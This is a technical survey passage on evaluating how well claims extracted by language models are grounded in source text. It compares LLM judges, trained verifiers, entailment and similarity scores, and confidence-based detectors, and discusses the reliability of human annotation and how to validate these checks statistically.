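*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain judging prompt with a much more detailed one. The plain prompt defines a claim as consistent if the document substantiates all the information in it, and the judge must end its answer with "yes" or "no". Partly supported, contradicted and invented claims therefore all get "no". This is enough for filtering claims, but someone trying to fix the extractor would have to reread the source to find out what kind of error it made.

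The detailed prompt, CLATTER, gives the judge these steps:

1. Split the claim into parts that are each true or false on their own.
2. For each part, quote the phrase in the document that confirms or disproves it. If there is no such phrase, mark the part as neutral.
3. Check whether the parts also hold in combination.
4. Accept the claim only if the document supports every part.

For the claim "the battery lasted nine hours and the screen is bright", the judge would quote the battery review for the first part, find nothing for the second and reject the claim. Step 3 is meant to catch claims that confuse two things. Eliav and colleagues give the example of a document about two women called Ann Jansson, one a footballer and the other a racewalker who won a medal. The claim that the footballer Ann Jansson won the medal splits into two parts that each match the document, but they match different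 people. In the answers the researchers read, the models carried out this step but never found an error of this kind.

The test used four ordinary language models and four reasoning models. ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines, LFQA contains long answers to questions, and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews. Each sample had 250 supported and 250 unsupported claims, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. The averages were:

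| Dataset | Ordinary models, plain prompt | Ordinary models, CLATTER | Reasoning models, plain prompt | Reasoning models, CLATTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 69.3% | 74.2% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| LFQA | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| TofuEval | 78.5% | 76.2% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Over the three datasets, CLATTER raised the reasoning models' average by 3.8 points, to 80.1%, and the ordinary models' average by 1.9 points. Part of the reasoning models' larger gain came from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improving on low scores. With the plain prompt, they scored only 70% and 71% on TofuEval, below every ordinary model. The two strongest reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 3.1 and 1.0 points on average. All eight models are now old, and current ones may need less guidance.

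Asking for evidence seems to matter more than splitting the claim. Eliav and colleagues added the instructions one at a time on 100 claims from each dataset. Splitting alone lowered the average accuracy of the eight models from 74.1% to 73.3%. Then asking the models to distinguish "neutral" from "contradicted" raised it to 75.0%, and requiring quotations raised it to 76.4%. These differences are small for a sample of 300 claims, but the models' reasoning also improved. DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 72% of the parts with the plain prompt and 97% with CLATTER.

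A program can also search the source for the judge's quotations. CLATTER uses many more tokens per verdict than the plain prompt.

### Small models trained to verify claims

Running a large model on every claim is expensive, so some researchers train small models only to check whether a source supports a claim. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a well-known example. Its developers used Llama 3.1 405B to write 35,000 training examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as GPT-4o. They also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets that includes the three in the CLATTER study.

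Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that explains each label it gives. They first had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations and labels for existing document-claim pairs. They dropped every example with a wrong label and every explanation that didn't make a small model more confident of the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward FaithLens for correct labels and for explanations that led an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to the correct label. An explanation could earn the second reward just by stating the label, so it is weaker evidence than a quotation.

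FaithLens was tested on LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that require several steps of reasoning. An earlier audit had found that 9.1% of the examples in these benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled, so the tests used a cleaned version. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones, not balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 claims |
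|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | not reported |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens has the highest average, but GPT-5.2, then new, did better on seven of the twelve datasets and tied on one. FaithLens's small lead comes mainly from two sets of summaries, where it was ahead by 6 and 7 points. It has a much clearer advantage in price, costing less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5.2.

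Comparing such figures across papers is risky. MiniCheck scored 89.0 on LFQA in this study, but Eliav and colleagues measured its accuracy on a sample of LFQA at 55.6%, barely better than guessing. The metrics, samples and labels differ, and the two groups may have used different versions of MiniCheck. Even so, the gap is far larger than most improvements reported in this field. A team choosing a verifier should test the candidates on its own labelled claims.

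### Similarity for strength, entailment for direction

*eTracer* (2026) describes a system that combines embeddings with an entailment model. The system splits an answer to a biomedical question into claims and compares each claim with every sentence in the retrieved documents. If the cosine similarity is 0.5 or less, it discards the pair. Otherwise the entailment model labels the pair, and the system multiplies the cosine similarity by +1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction or 0 for neutral.

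Suppose "lasted nine hours" and "lasted five hours" have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.93 with the review's first sentence. These are almost equal, but the final scores are +0.95 and −0.93. The cosine helps find the sentence that a claim is about, and the entailment label shows whether that sentence agrees with the claim.

Negating a claim separates the two measures in the same way. Evidence that supported the original claim should contradict the negated one, and vice versa. In *eTracer*'s human-labelled data, the labels flipped in about 90% of cases. The cosine similarity between claim and evidence would typically change very little.

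The similarity filter cut the average time from 22 to 14 seconds with little loss of accuracy. F1 fell from 0.709 to 0.705 for supporting evidence and from 0.946 to 0.939 for contradicting evidence.

*eTracer* also reports a *claim entailment ratio*, the share of claims that follow from the answer they came from. This is the same check used for extracted claims, with the answer as the source. The ratio was 93.0% for the full system, which tries again when a claim fails the check, and 30.9% for a model that had to split the answer and find the evidence in one step, because that model tended to copy from the retrieved documents. A copied sentence has perfect similarity with its evidence even if the answer never mentioned it, so evidence similarity can be high when extraction is very poor.

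In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of the system that drops the embeddings and the splitting step. One small model reads all the sentences of the answer and the documents together, then labels every pair. They argue that seeing both supporting and contradicting sentences helps the model because the two often look alike.

Their test distinguishes explicit contradictions, such as a negation or a changed fact, from implicit ones, which take some inference to detect. For example, "I had to plug it in at lunch" would implicitly contradict "runs for a full working day". With seven worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 89.5 on explicit contradictions but only 61.5 on implicit ones. The small model scored 95.2 and 85.4.

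People wrote most of these contradictions for the test and put them in separate paragraphs, so the small model may partly have learned to recognise such paragraphs. Shuffling the sentences cut its overall F1 for contradictions from 89.2 to about 70. But the small model found 18 of 24 contradictions that occurred naturally in the documents, while a matched model that read one pair of sentences at a time found only one.

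The same study gives a reason to ask judges for contradicting evidence as well as supporting evidence. Thirty people decided whether to cite sentences from an answer, with correct evidence highlighted in the documents. When a document contradicted a sentence, they made the right decision 23.4% of the time if they saw only supporting evidence and 51.9% if they saw both kinds.

### Agreement among repeated samples

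Some detectors look for signs that the model was unsure when it wrote the claim. *SelfCheckGPT*, from 2023, has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the new answers support the original one. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other. In its simplest form, it then computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If an extractor reads the battery review ten times and returns "nine hours" seven times and "five hours" three times, H is about 0.61. If it returns "speakers loud" all ten times, H is 0, the lowest possible value, and the claim passes. Repetition exposes random slips but not a consistent misreading.

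Two extraction runs can also select different claims from the same review, and both selections can be faithful. The program therefore has to match claims about the same thing before it counts disagreements.

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the entailment model with embeddings, which are cheaper because the program embeds each answer once instead of comparing every pair with a model. Two answers with embeddings u and v get the weight

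w = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the best value found in the paper, and vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37 and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007, so only near-identical answers count as agreeing. The method treats the weights as links in a network and computes an entropy from how easily a signal would spread through it. At the paper's settings, ten identical answers give an entropy of about 1.30 and ten unrelated ones about 2.30.

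The average AUROC was 0.793 over five datasets and six old models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers withheld the source passages in four of the datasets to make the models less certain, so this wasn't a test of grounding. The fifth dataset, SVAMP, is a set of short arithmetic problems, and semantic entropy beat the new method on it with all six models. One likely reason is that the answers are numbers, which embeddings represent poorly.

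### Confidence in individual words

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low value can indicate a guess. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, turn these probabilities into a score that needs only one response. The "span" in the name is a pair of neighbouring words in the model's output, not a stretch of the source. The calculation is:

1. Average the token probabilities within each word.
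2. Average the results for each pair of neighbouring words.
3. Take the lowest pair average, C, and report −ln C as the risk.

If the three words of "lasted five hours" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.98, the two adjacent pairs average 0.60 and 0.64. The risk is the negative logarithm of the lower average, −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Averaging over a long response would hide the low-probability word, while using only the lowest token probability would flag many rare but correct names.

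The average AUROC was about 0.79 across four question sets and four models. The labels came from comparing each response with a reference answer, and one version of the labels counted a response as correct if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. That rule would accept "U.S. Highway 70" when the answer is "U.S. Highway 60".

The AUROC was only 0.587 on 899 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth. This result is more relevant to grounding because RAGTruth's responses are based on supplied text. Copying also tends to make a model confident, so an extractor that copies "speakers loud" and drops the negation may give both words a high probability.

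Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can confidently repeat an error, so comparing several responses may not reveal it. Detectors that examine a single response may miss such an error too. Neither kind of detector compares the claim with the source, so at best they show which claims deserve a closer look.

### Where judges go wrong

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.0% on TofuEval with the plain prompt and 78.0% with CLATTER. Its accuracy fell to 65.8% with a third prompt, which instructed it to write questions about the claim, answer them from both the claim and the document, and compare the answers. The same prompt helped the four reasoning models on average. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised the share of contradictions GPT-4o found in Chu and colleagues' test from 48.6% to 65.0%.

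Judges can also fill gaps in the source from their own knowledge. GPT-4o probably did this in the Claimify study when it accepted that the Curiosity rover was NASA's. Telling the judge to use only the source may help, but this needs testing, for example by changing a well-known fact in the source and checking whether the judge still accepts the original claim. Outside knowledge is less of a problem for an obscure gadget than for a famous phone whose screen is described many times in the judge's training data.

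Even a strong judge performs better on some types of text than on others. Across the twelve datasets, GPT-5.2's macro-F1 ranged from 72.7, on a set of news summaries, to 93.5. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, missed a third of the false answers in HaluEval.

A judge can do worse than guessing. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The judge and two other detectors tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones. The best detector, in which the model evaluated its own response, had an AUROC of only 0.688. These results pool three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37, so a detector could get a misleading AUROC by scoring one area higher than another. The results are a good reason to check that a higher score does indicate hallucination before using it, but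 they are weak evidence about judges in general.

### The automatic checks compared

The costs in dollars come from Si and colleagues' figures, at late 2025 prices.

| Check | Inputs | Cost per claim | Locates evidence? | Errors it can catch | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | claim or quotation, source | milliseconds | yes | invented quotations, changed words | lost negation, wrong speaker |
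| Span similarity | claim, source, embeddings | one run of a small encoder | yes, the closest span | content on a different subject | changed numbers, negation, wrong speaker |
| NLI model | claim, source | one small-model run per passage | only the best passage | changed numbers, many contradictions | scattered evidence, unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Trained verifier | claim, source | about $0.0001 | sometimes, in an explanation | most kinds, including some that need inference | varies with the kind of text |
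| LLM judge, plain prompt | claim, source, instructions | about $0.001 to $0.013 | no | most kinds | implicit contradictions, additions that are true but not in the source |
| LLM judge with quotations | claim, source, instructions | more than a plain judge | yes | partly supported claims, most other kinds | errors in combining separate facts |
| Repeated samples | source, about ten extractions | about ten extractions, plus comparisons | no | random slips | consistent misreadings |
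| Token confidence | token probabilities from the extractor | almost nothing | no | hesitant guesses | confident errors, misleading copies |

At these prices, checking three million claims would cost roughly $250 with FaithLens, $3,000 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $38,000 with GPT-5.2. Short reviews should cost less to check, because many of the benchmark documents are much longer. A large judge is still expensive at that scale, but a small verifier is cheap enough that cost is no longer a strong reason to rely on span similarity alone.

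## How reliable are human judgements, and how is a score checked against them?

Most accuracy figures for automatic checks come from comparing the check's results with labels that people assigned. Those labels contain errors too, and sometimes the annotators judged something different from what the check is meant to measure. Readers need to know what the annotators had to decide before relying on a comparison between a span similarity score and human labels.

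### What annotators are asked

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the labels depend on the question asked. Three small language models each answered 300 questions that came with short reference answers. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81. LLM judges then labelled the same answers using two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as anything the reference doesn't support, while the correctness prompt limits it to contradictions and false details. The two labels should differ when an answer is right but adds a true detail missing from the reference, such as "Paris, on the Seine" when the reference is just "Paris".

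On the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, of which the annotator considered 147 correct, the results were:

| Judge | Correct answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers flagged, correctness prompt | Kappa with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 40 | 0.02, then 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 | 32 | 0.19, then 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 24 | 0.69, then 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 took the faithfulness prompt literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have judged whether claims were true, whichever prompt it got. Human annotators could easily differ in the same way if their instructions allow both readings.

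The study also shows how labels about truth can mislead someone measuring grounding. An entailment model that treated the reference as the source had a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.05 with the human truth labels, while BERTScore reached 0.32 to 0.49. The entailment model was probably right in many cases that a short reference didn't entail a longer answer, so these figures don't show that similarity is a better test of grounding than entailment.

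With extracted claims, the usual danger is that an annotator judges whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it, and so accepts "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the source doesn't mention NASA. Some published rules invite this confusion. In *CrossHallu* (2026), the annotator had to label a response as a hallucination if it contained errors, inventions or anything the reference answer didn't support, and as faithful if it was accurate and relevant. An accurate, relevant response that includes a detail missing from the reference meets both definitions.

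Instructions for a grounding check should tell annotators to use only the source and to label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not stated". They should also include rules for mixed and borderline claims. Asking annotators to mark the sentence they based their label on takes a little longer, but makes disagreements much easier to resolve.

### Agreement on a different question

Raters can agree almost perfectly without providing any evidence that claims are grounded in their source. *Mapping the Challenges of HCI* (Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen, 2023) used language models to list the research challenges in 879 papers from a 2023 conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). GPT-3.5 extracted 34,638 statements, and GPT-4 chose about five per paper, copying nearly all of them word for word.

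To see how close the statements were to the papers, they embedded each GPT-3.5 statement and every sentence of its paper, then kept the closest sentence for each statement. The mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.075, so the mean similarity was 0.925. The median distance was 0.063, and a quarter of the statements were more than 0.109 from their closest sentence. This measure closely resembles the span similarity score, with whole sentences as the candidates.

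Two raters also examined the statements from 45 papers and agreed, with a kappa of 0.97, that they were plausible research challenges. But a statement can be plausible even if the paper doesn't support it. If someone swapped the statements from two papers, they would be just as plausible, but most would have no support in the paper they were now assigned to.

Another part of the evaluation comes closer to measuring grounding. A researcher listed the main challenges in the same 45 papers without seeing GPT-4's lists, and two of the study's authors compared the results. They found a full match for about 65% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.86. Two faithful readers can pick different challenges from a long paper, so the mismatches don't show that GPT-4 invented anything. The researcher also got tired and at times scanned headlines and copied sentences. Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen report no confirmed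 hallucinations in the sample, but they describe following up statements that looked suspicious rather than checking every statement against its paper.

They also print five statements from one paper next to their best-matching sentences, and some of these pairs are rather loose. One statement is that there is a "need to elevate diverse voices", but the closest sentence is only a question about whose voices the paper's method should elevate. Another is about the "appropriation and ownership of personal data", and its match describes taking something for one's own use without permission from whoever controls the data. Such loose pairs are surprising given the mean similarity of 0.925. The encoder was a version of mpnet, and Liu and Shu found that unrelated texts have an average cosine of about 0.15 or less in an mpnet model, so 0.925 should mean that two sentences are nearly the same. They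 give no distances for the five pairs, which may come from the looser end of the distribution, but reading the pairs still reveals more about support than the mean does.

### How often annotators are right

Even trained annotators make many mistakes when the source is long. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 people over two rounds to check answers against documents averaging 9,300 characters. Afterwards, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

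If annotators chose between two labels and made their mistakes independently, two who agreed would be right slightly more often:

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

The lower figure suggests that some sentences mislead most readers. A second annotator catches mistakes caused by inattention, but helps less when a sentence is easy to misread.

To get better labels, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each sentence and added two more if they disagreed. If fewer than three of the four agreed, another two joined. In a later round, the researchers removed the weakest annotators and had three people label every answer. For short reviews, two annotators and a discussion are probably enough. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), pairs of native speakers who had been trained on a detailed protocol labelled edited texts without seeing the intended label, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their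 average kappa was 0.83. Kappa should always be calculated from the labels before discussion, because the discussion removes all disagreement.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most claims are supported, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of claims labelled as supported, averaged across annotators. Suppose again that two annotators each call 95 of 100 claims supported and agree on 90. Kappa is −0.05, but chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or 0.89.

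With these numbers, each annotator flagged five claims as unsupported, and they had none in common. The higher AC1 therefore does not mean that kappa is wrong, because the annotators disagreed on exactly the claims that the check has to find. A validation report should include how many claims each annotator flagged and how many both flagged. When the labels are balanced, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. In *CrossHallu*, a human expert and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of the items, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.82.

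Language models can label claims for much less money than people can, but using their labels to test another language model is risky. Chen and colleagues replaced their human test labels with the verdicts of an LLM judge, which were 74.9% accurate. A detector that used the same judging prompt with a few worked examples was 93.0% accurate against these labels, but 73.8% accurate against the human labels. The detector and the judge made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. Random errors in the labels lower measured accuracy instead. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same detector's measured accuracy fell to 65.6%.

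### When one label covers several claims

A summary is faithful only if the source supports all of it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether annotators apply this rule when they give a whole summary a single label. Suppose a summary has three sentences, two supported (labelled 1) and one unsupported (labelled 0). Under the rule, the summary's label is the minimum of the sentence labels, 0, so it is unfaithful. An annotator with a good overall impression might give a judgement closer to the mean, 0.67, and call the summary faithful.

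The benchmarks they used had no human labels for individual sentences, so five open language models judged each sentence instead. Zhang, Feng and Zhou then correlated the existing summary labels with the minimum and with the mean of these judgements. They also looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five models flagged the same problem area, meaning at least one sentence each, and reviewed sentences that all five had flagged. The correlations in this table are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

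| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Reviewed sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean had the higher correlation with all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and with three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

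These correlations are weaker evidence about annotators than they seem. The clearest gap is on HaluEval, which labels summaries without annotators by counting the originals as faithful and ChatGPT's altered versions as hallucinated. On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences in a manual sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. Calling a text faithful if even one sentence is supported matched the labels there about as well as the mean did, although annotators are unlikely to use that rule.

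Model errors could also explain the pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the mean only a little. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how often a model could be wrong before its errors alone would produce the pattern. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5%. The five estimated error rates were between 12.2% and 15.9%, but each had a confidence interval that reached at least 22%, so model errors could still explain the pattern on that dataset.

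The manual review is more convincing because it found errors in texts with a positive label. However, the researchers did the reviewing themselves and labelled only sentences that all five models had flagged, which meant they could infer how the models had classified them.

They also repeated the test on individual sentences that people had labelled, splitting each into about five smaller claims, which is closer to claim extraction. The mean again had the higher correlation in all ten comparisons, although false alarms are a bigger problem here. A model that misjudges each smaller claim 10% of the time, independently, will flag at least one in 41% of fully supported sentences. All five models flagged the same smaller claim in 13.9% of the "faithful" sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers checked ten of these cases from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from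 the first and five from the second. If those small samples are representative, about 5% of the sentences that people had approved contained an error.

The confirmed errors are easy to miss. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another gave 40% as the increase in sales-tax collection, but according to the source, collection rose from 32% to 40%. A third described a resolution as passing unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

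A single verdict on everything a model extracted from a review would hide the errors that matter most, so it is better to label each claim separately and split any claim that makes two points. If annotators forgive small errors, a lenient metric will agree with them better than a strict one, which affects the choice of metric.

### Automatic scores against human grades

Ullrich and colleagues had people grade extracted claims directly, which few studies have done. Five systems extracted 1,110 claims from 40 short Wikipedia passages. Annotators graded each claim's faithfulness from 0 to 3 without knowing which system had produced it, and the researchers then counted only the top grade as faithful. On the roughly 23% of claims that several people graded, the annotators agreed 84% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 and AC1 was 0.83, and they again differ because most claims had the same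 label.

The automatic metric was AlignScore, rounded to faithful or unfaithful at 0.5. Its F1 against the human grades was 0.92, which Ullrich and colleagues take as support for using it at scale. But 84% of the claims had the top grade. A program that called every claim faithful would have a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of

2 × 0.84 × 1 / (0.84 + 1) = 0.91

So an F1 of 0.92 is barely better than not checking. AlignScore may still be useful, since its F1 for the unfaithful claims could be decent, but the study doesn't report that figure. Balanced accuracy or AUROC would have been more informative.

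AlignScore did rank the five extraction systems in nearly the same order as people did, with one tie:

| Extraction system | Human grades | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| fine-tuned Mistral | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| T5, all claims at once | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| T5, one claim at a time | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| QACG, an older pipeline | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The AlignScore averages cover all 444 test passages and the human averages only 40, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the AlignScore average is 5 to 12 points higher for every system. A metric can be good enough for choosing between extractors and still badly underestimate how many claims are wrong.

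Two studies from 2024 compared similarity and entailment metrics on the same human labels. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, used 12,681 pairs of a statement by an AI search engine and a web page it cited. People had judged that the page gave full support in 6,616 cases, partial support in 1,445 and none in 4,620. In one partial case, the page confirmed that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but not where the island is. The AUROCs for telling these levels apart were:

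| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS, a large entailment model | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| AlignScore | 0.908 | 0.814 | 0.698 |
| BERTScore | 0.916 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| BARTScore | 0.874 | 0.754 | 0.713 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.578 | 0.528 | 0.555 |

The GPT-3.5 result is only of historical interest, as later judges are far better. The comparison between BERTScore and the entailment models remains more relevant. BERTScore was about as good as those models at separating full support from none, which often only requires noticing that a page is about something else. It was clearly worse at separating full support from partial support. The second task matters more for extraction, because extractors often add a detail to an otherwise correct claim, and a partly supported claim counts as ungrounded.

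These figures may overstate how well similarity works. The web pages were too long for most of the metrics, so the researchers cut them into passages of up to 150 words and used word overlap to find those containing the evidence people had marked. BERTScore also ran on a model already trained on entailment examples. In addition, BERTScore isn't a span similarity score, because it doesn't average token embeddings.

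### Validating a span similarity score

A team could test a span similarity score against human labels on its own data in a few days:

1. Divide the claims into bands by score, with exact copies in a band of their own, and draw a random sample from each. Record what share of all claims each band contains.
2. Have two people label every sampled claim against the whole source. Show the claims in random order, and hide the score, the best-matching span and the name of the extractor.
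3. Record their agreement, including how many unsupported claims each person found, and then settle the disagreements.
4. Compute the AUROC, and the share of errors caught and false positive rate at the chosen cutoff. Compute the same figures for plain word overlap and for claim length.
5. Count the misses separately for changed numbers, lost negations, wrong speakers, added details and inventions.
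6. Add pairs of harmless and harmful edits with equal word overlap, as in the Frias audit.
7. Repeat the test on a second kind of text without changing the cutoff.

Sampling across the score range is necessary because a purely random sample may contain very few low scores. But it distorts the totals unless the analysis weights each score band by its share of all claims. Suppose that 80% of all claims are exact copies, and a team labels 100 copies and 100 other claims. It finds 2 unsupported claims among the copies and 30 among the rest, and the score flags 20 of those 30 and none of the copies. Without weights, the error rate is 32/200, or 16%, and the detection rate is 20/32, or 63%. With weights, the error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The flagged errors are 0.2 × 20% = 4% of all claims, so the detection rate is 4/7.6, or 53%. Weighting lowers the detection rate because copies are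 80% of all claims but only half of the sample, and the verbatim rule gives them all a perfect score.

The number of unsupported claims limits how precisely the score's performance can be estimated. If a simple random sample contains 50 of them and the score catches 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With 50 unsupported and 150 supported claims, an AUROC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.08 in each direction. Estimates for single error types are much less precise. If the score catches two of ten claims that dropped a negation from the source, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 56%. It is therefore worth writing extra examples of the rarer types and reporting their results separately from those for natural errors.

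Matched pairs of edits show whether the score responds to meaning or only to wording. For the source "The strap broke after two weeks", one edit could be "The strap snapped after two weeks" and the other "The strap broke after two months". Each changes one word, but only the second misstates the source. If the score ranks the harmless edit higher in only about half of such pairs, it isn't detecting this kind of error, even if its overall AUROC is high.

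Scoring claims against mismatched sources gives a null distribution, which can be used to set a provisional cutoff. The team should then confirm or correct that cutoff using one part of the labelled data and report results on the rest. Repeating the check on a second kind of text, such as restaurant reviews after electronics reviews, shows how much the cutoff depends on the subject and the reviewers' style.

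### Correcting an estimated error rate

The share of claims that a check flags is usually not the share that is unsupported, because the check misses some errors and raises some false alarms. If a team knows how often each happens, it can correct for both. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that the check flags, and *specificity* is the share of supported claims that it passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate. If the true error rate is p, then

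flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a check flags 25% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.25 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.50, or 30%. In a set of 1,000 claims, 300 would be unsupported. The check would flag 180 of those and 70 of the 700 supported claims, 250 in all. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

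Small errors in the inputs can change the result substantially. With a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimate falls to 22%, and with 0.95 it rises to 36%. The problem is worse for weaker checks, because the denominator approaches zero as the check gets closer to guessing. If the flagged rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means that the specificity was measured on a different kind of text.

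Sensitivity can also change when a team switches to another extractor. Suppose a score catches 90% of inventions and 30% of wrong details, so its sensitivity is 0.60 when the two are equally common. A better extractor might invent less, so that wrong details make up four fifths of its errors. The sensitivity would then be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. If the check still flagged 25% of claims with a specificity of 0.90, the true error rate would be 0.15/0.32, or 47%, but a team still using the old sensitivity would report 30%. A team that changes extractors therefore needs a new labelled sample, even if it keeps the same check.

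The correction applies only to the total. A team that knows 30% of its claims are unsupported still can't tell which 120 of the 750 unflagged claims are unsupported.

### A staged pipeline

Similarity is more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, a companion paper on the same search-engine data, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used each metric to rank passages by how well they supported a statement. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a value that is 1 when the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. BARTScore had 0.881 and BERTScore 0.867, compared with 0.847 for AlignScore and 0.846 for AutoAIS. The differences are small, and labelling the passages by word overlap may account for some of them. But similarity was at least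 as good at this task, and comparing embeddings takes much less computation than running an entailment model on every passage.

This suggests dividing the work as follows:

1. **Locate.** Use span similarity to find the few passages closest to the claim, and extend each to full sentences with their neighbours. Skip this step for short reviews.
2. **Decide.** Give the claim and the passages to an entailment model or an LLM judge. A high similarity score never lets a claim skip this step, since "lasted five hours" and "speakers loud" both score well.
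3. **Retry.** Check rejected claims again with the whole source, or with as much of it as the model can read, in case the search missed the evidence.
4. **Audit.** Have people label a random sample of the accepted claims and another of the rejected ones, without seeing the verdicts.

An audit should include accepted claims as well as rejected ones, even though most of the visible errors are among the rejected. Auditing only the rejected claims shows how many good claims the pipeline throws away but not how many bad ones it lets through. Auditors should also see the whole source, because a highlighted span could lead them to miss a correction three sentences later.

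The audit sample also gives an upper limit on the share of accepted claims that are unsupported. If people check 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and find no unsupported ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 claims without finding an unsupported one, and at that level their own mistakes would matter more than the sample size.
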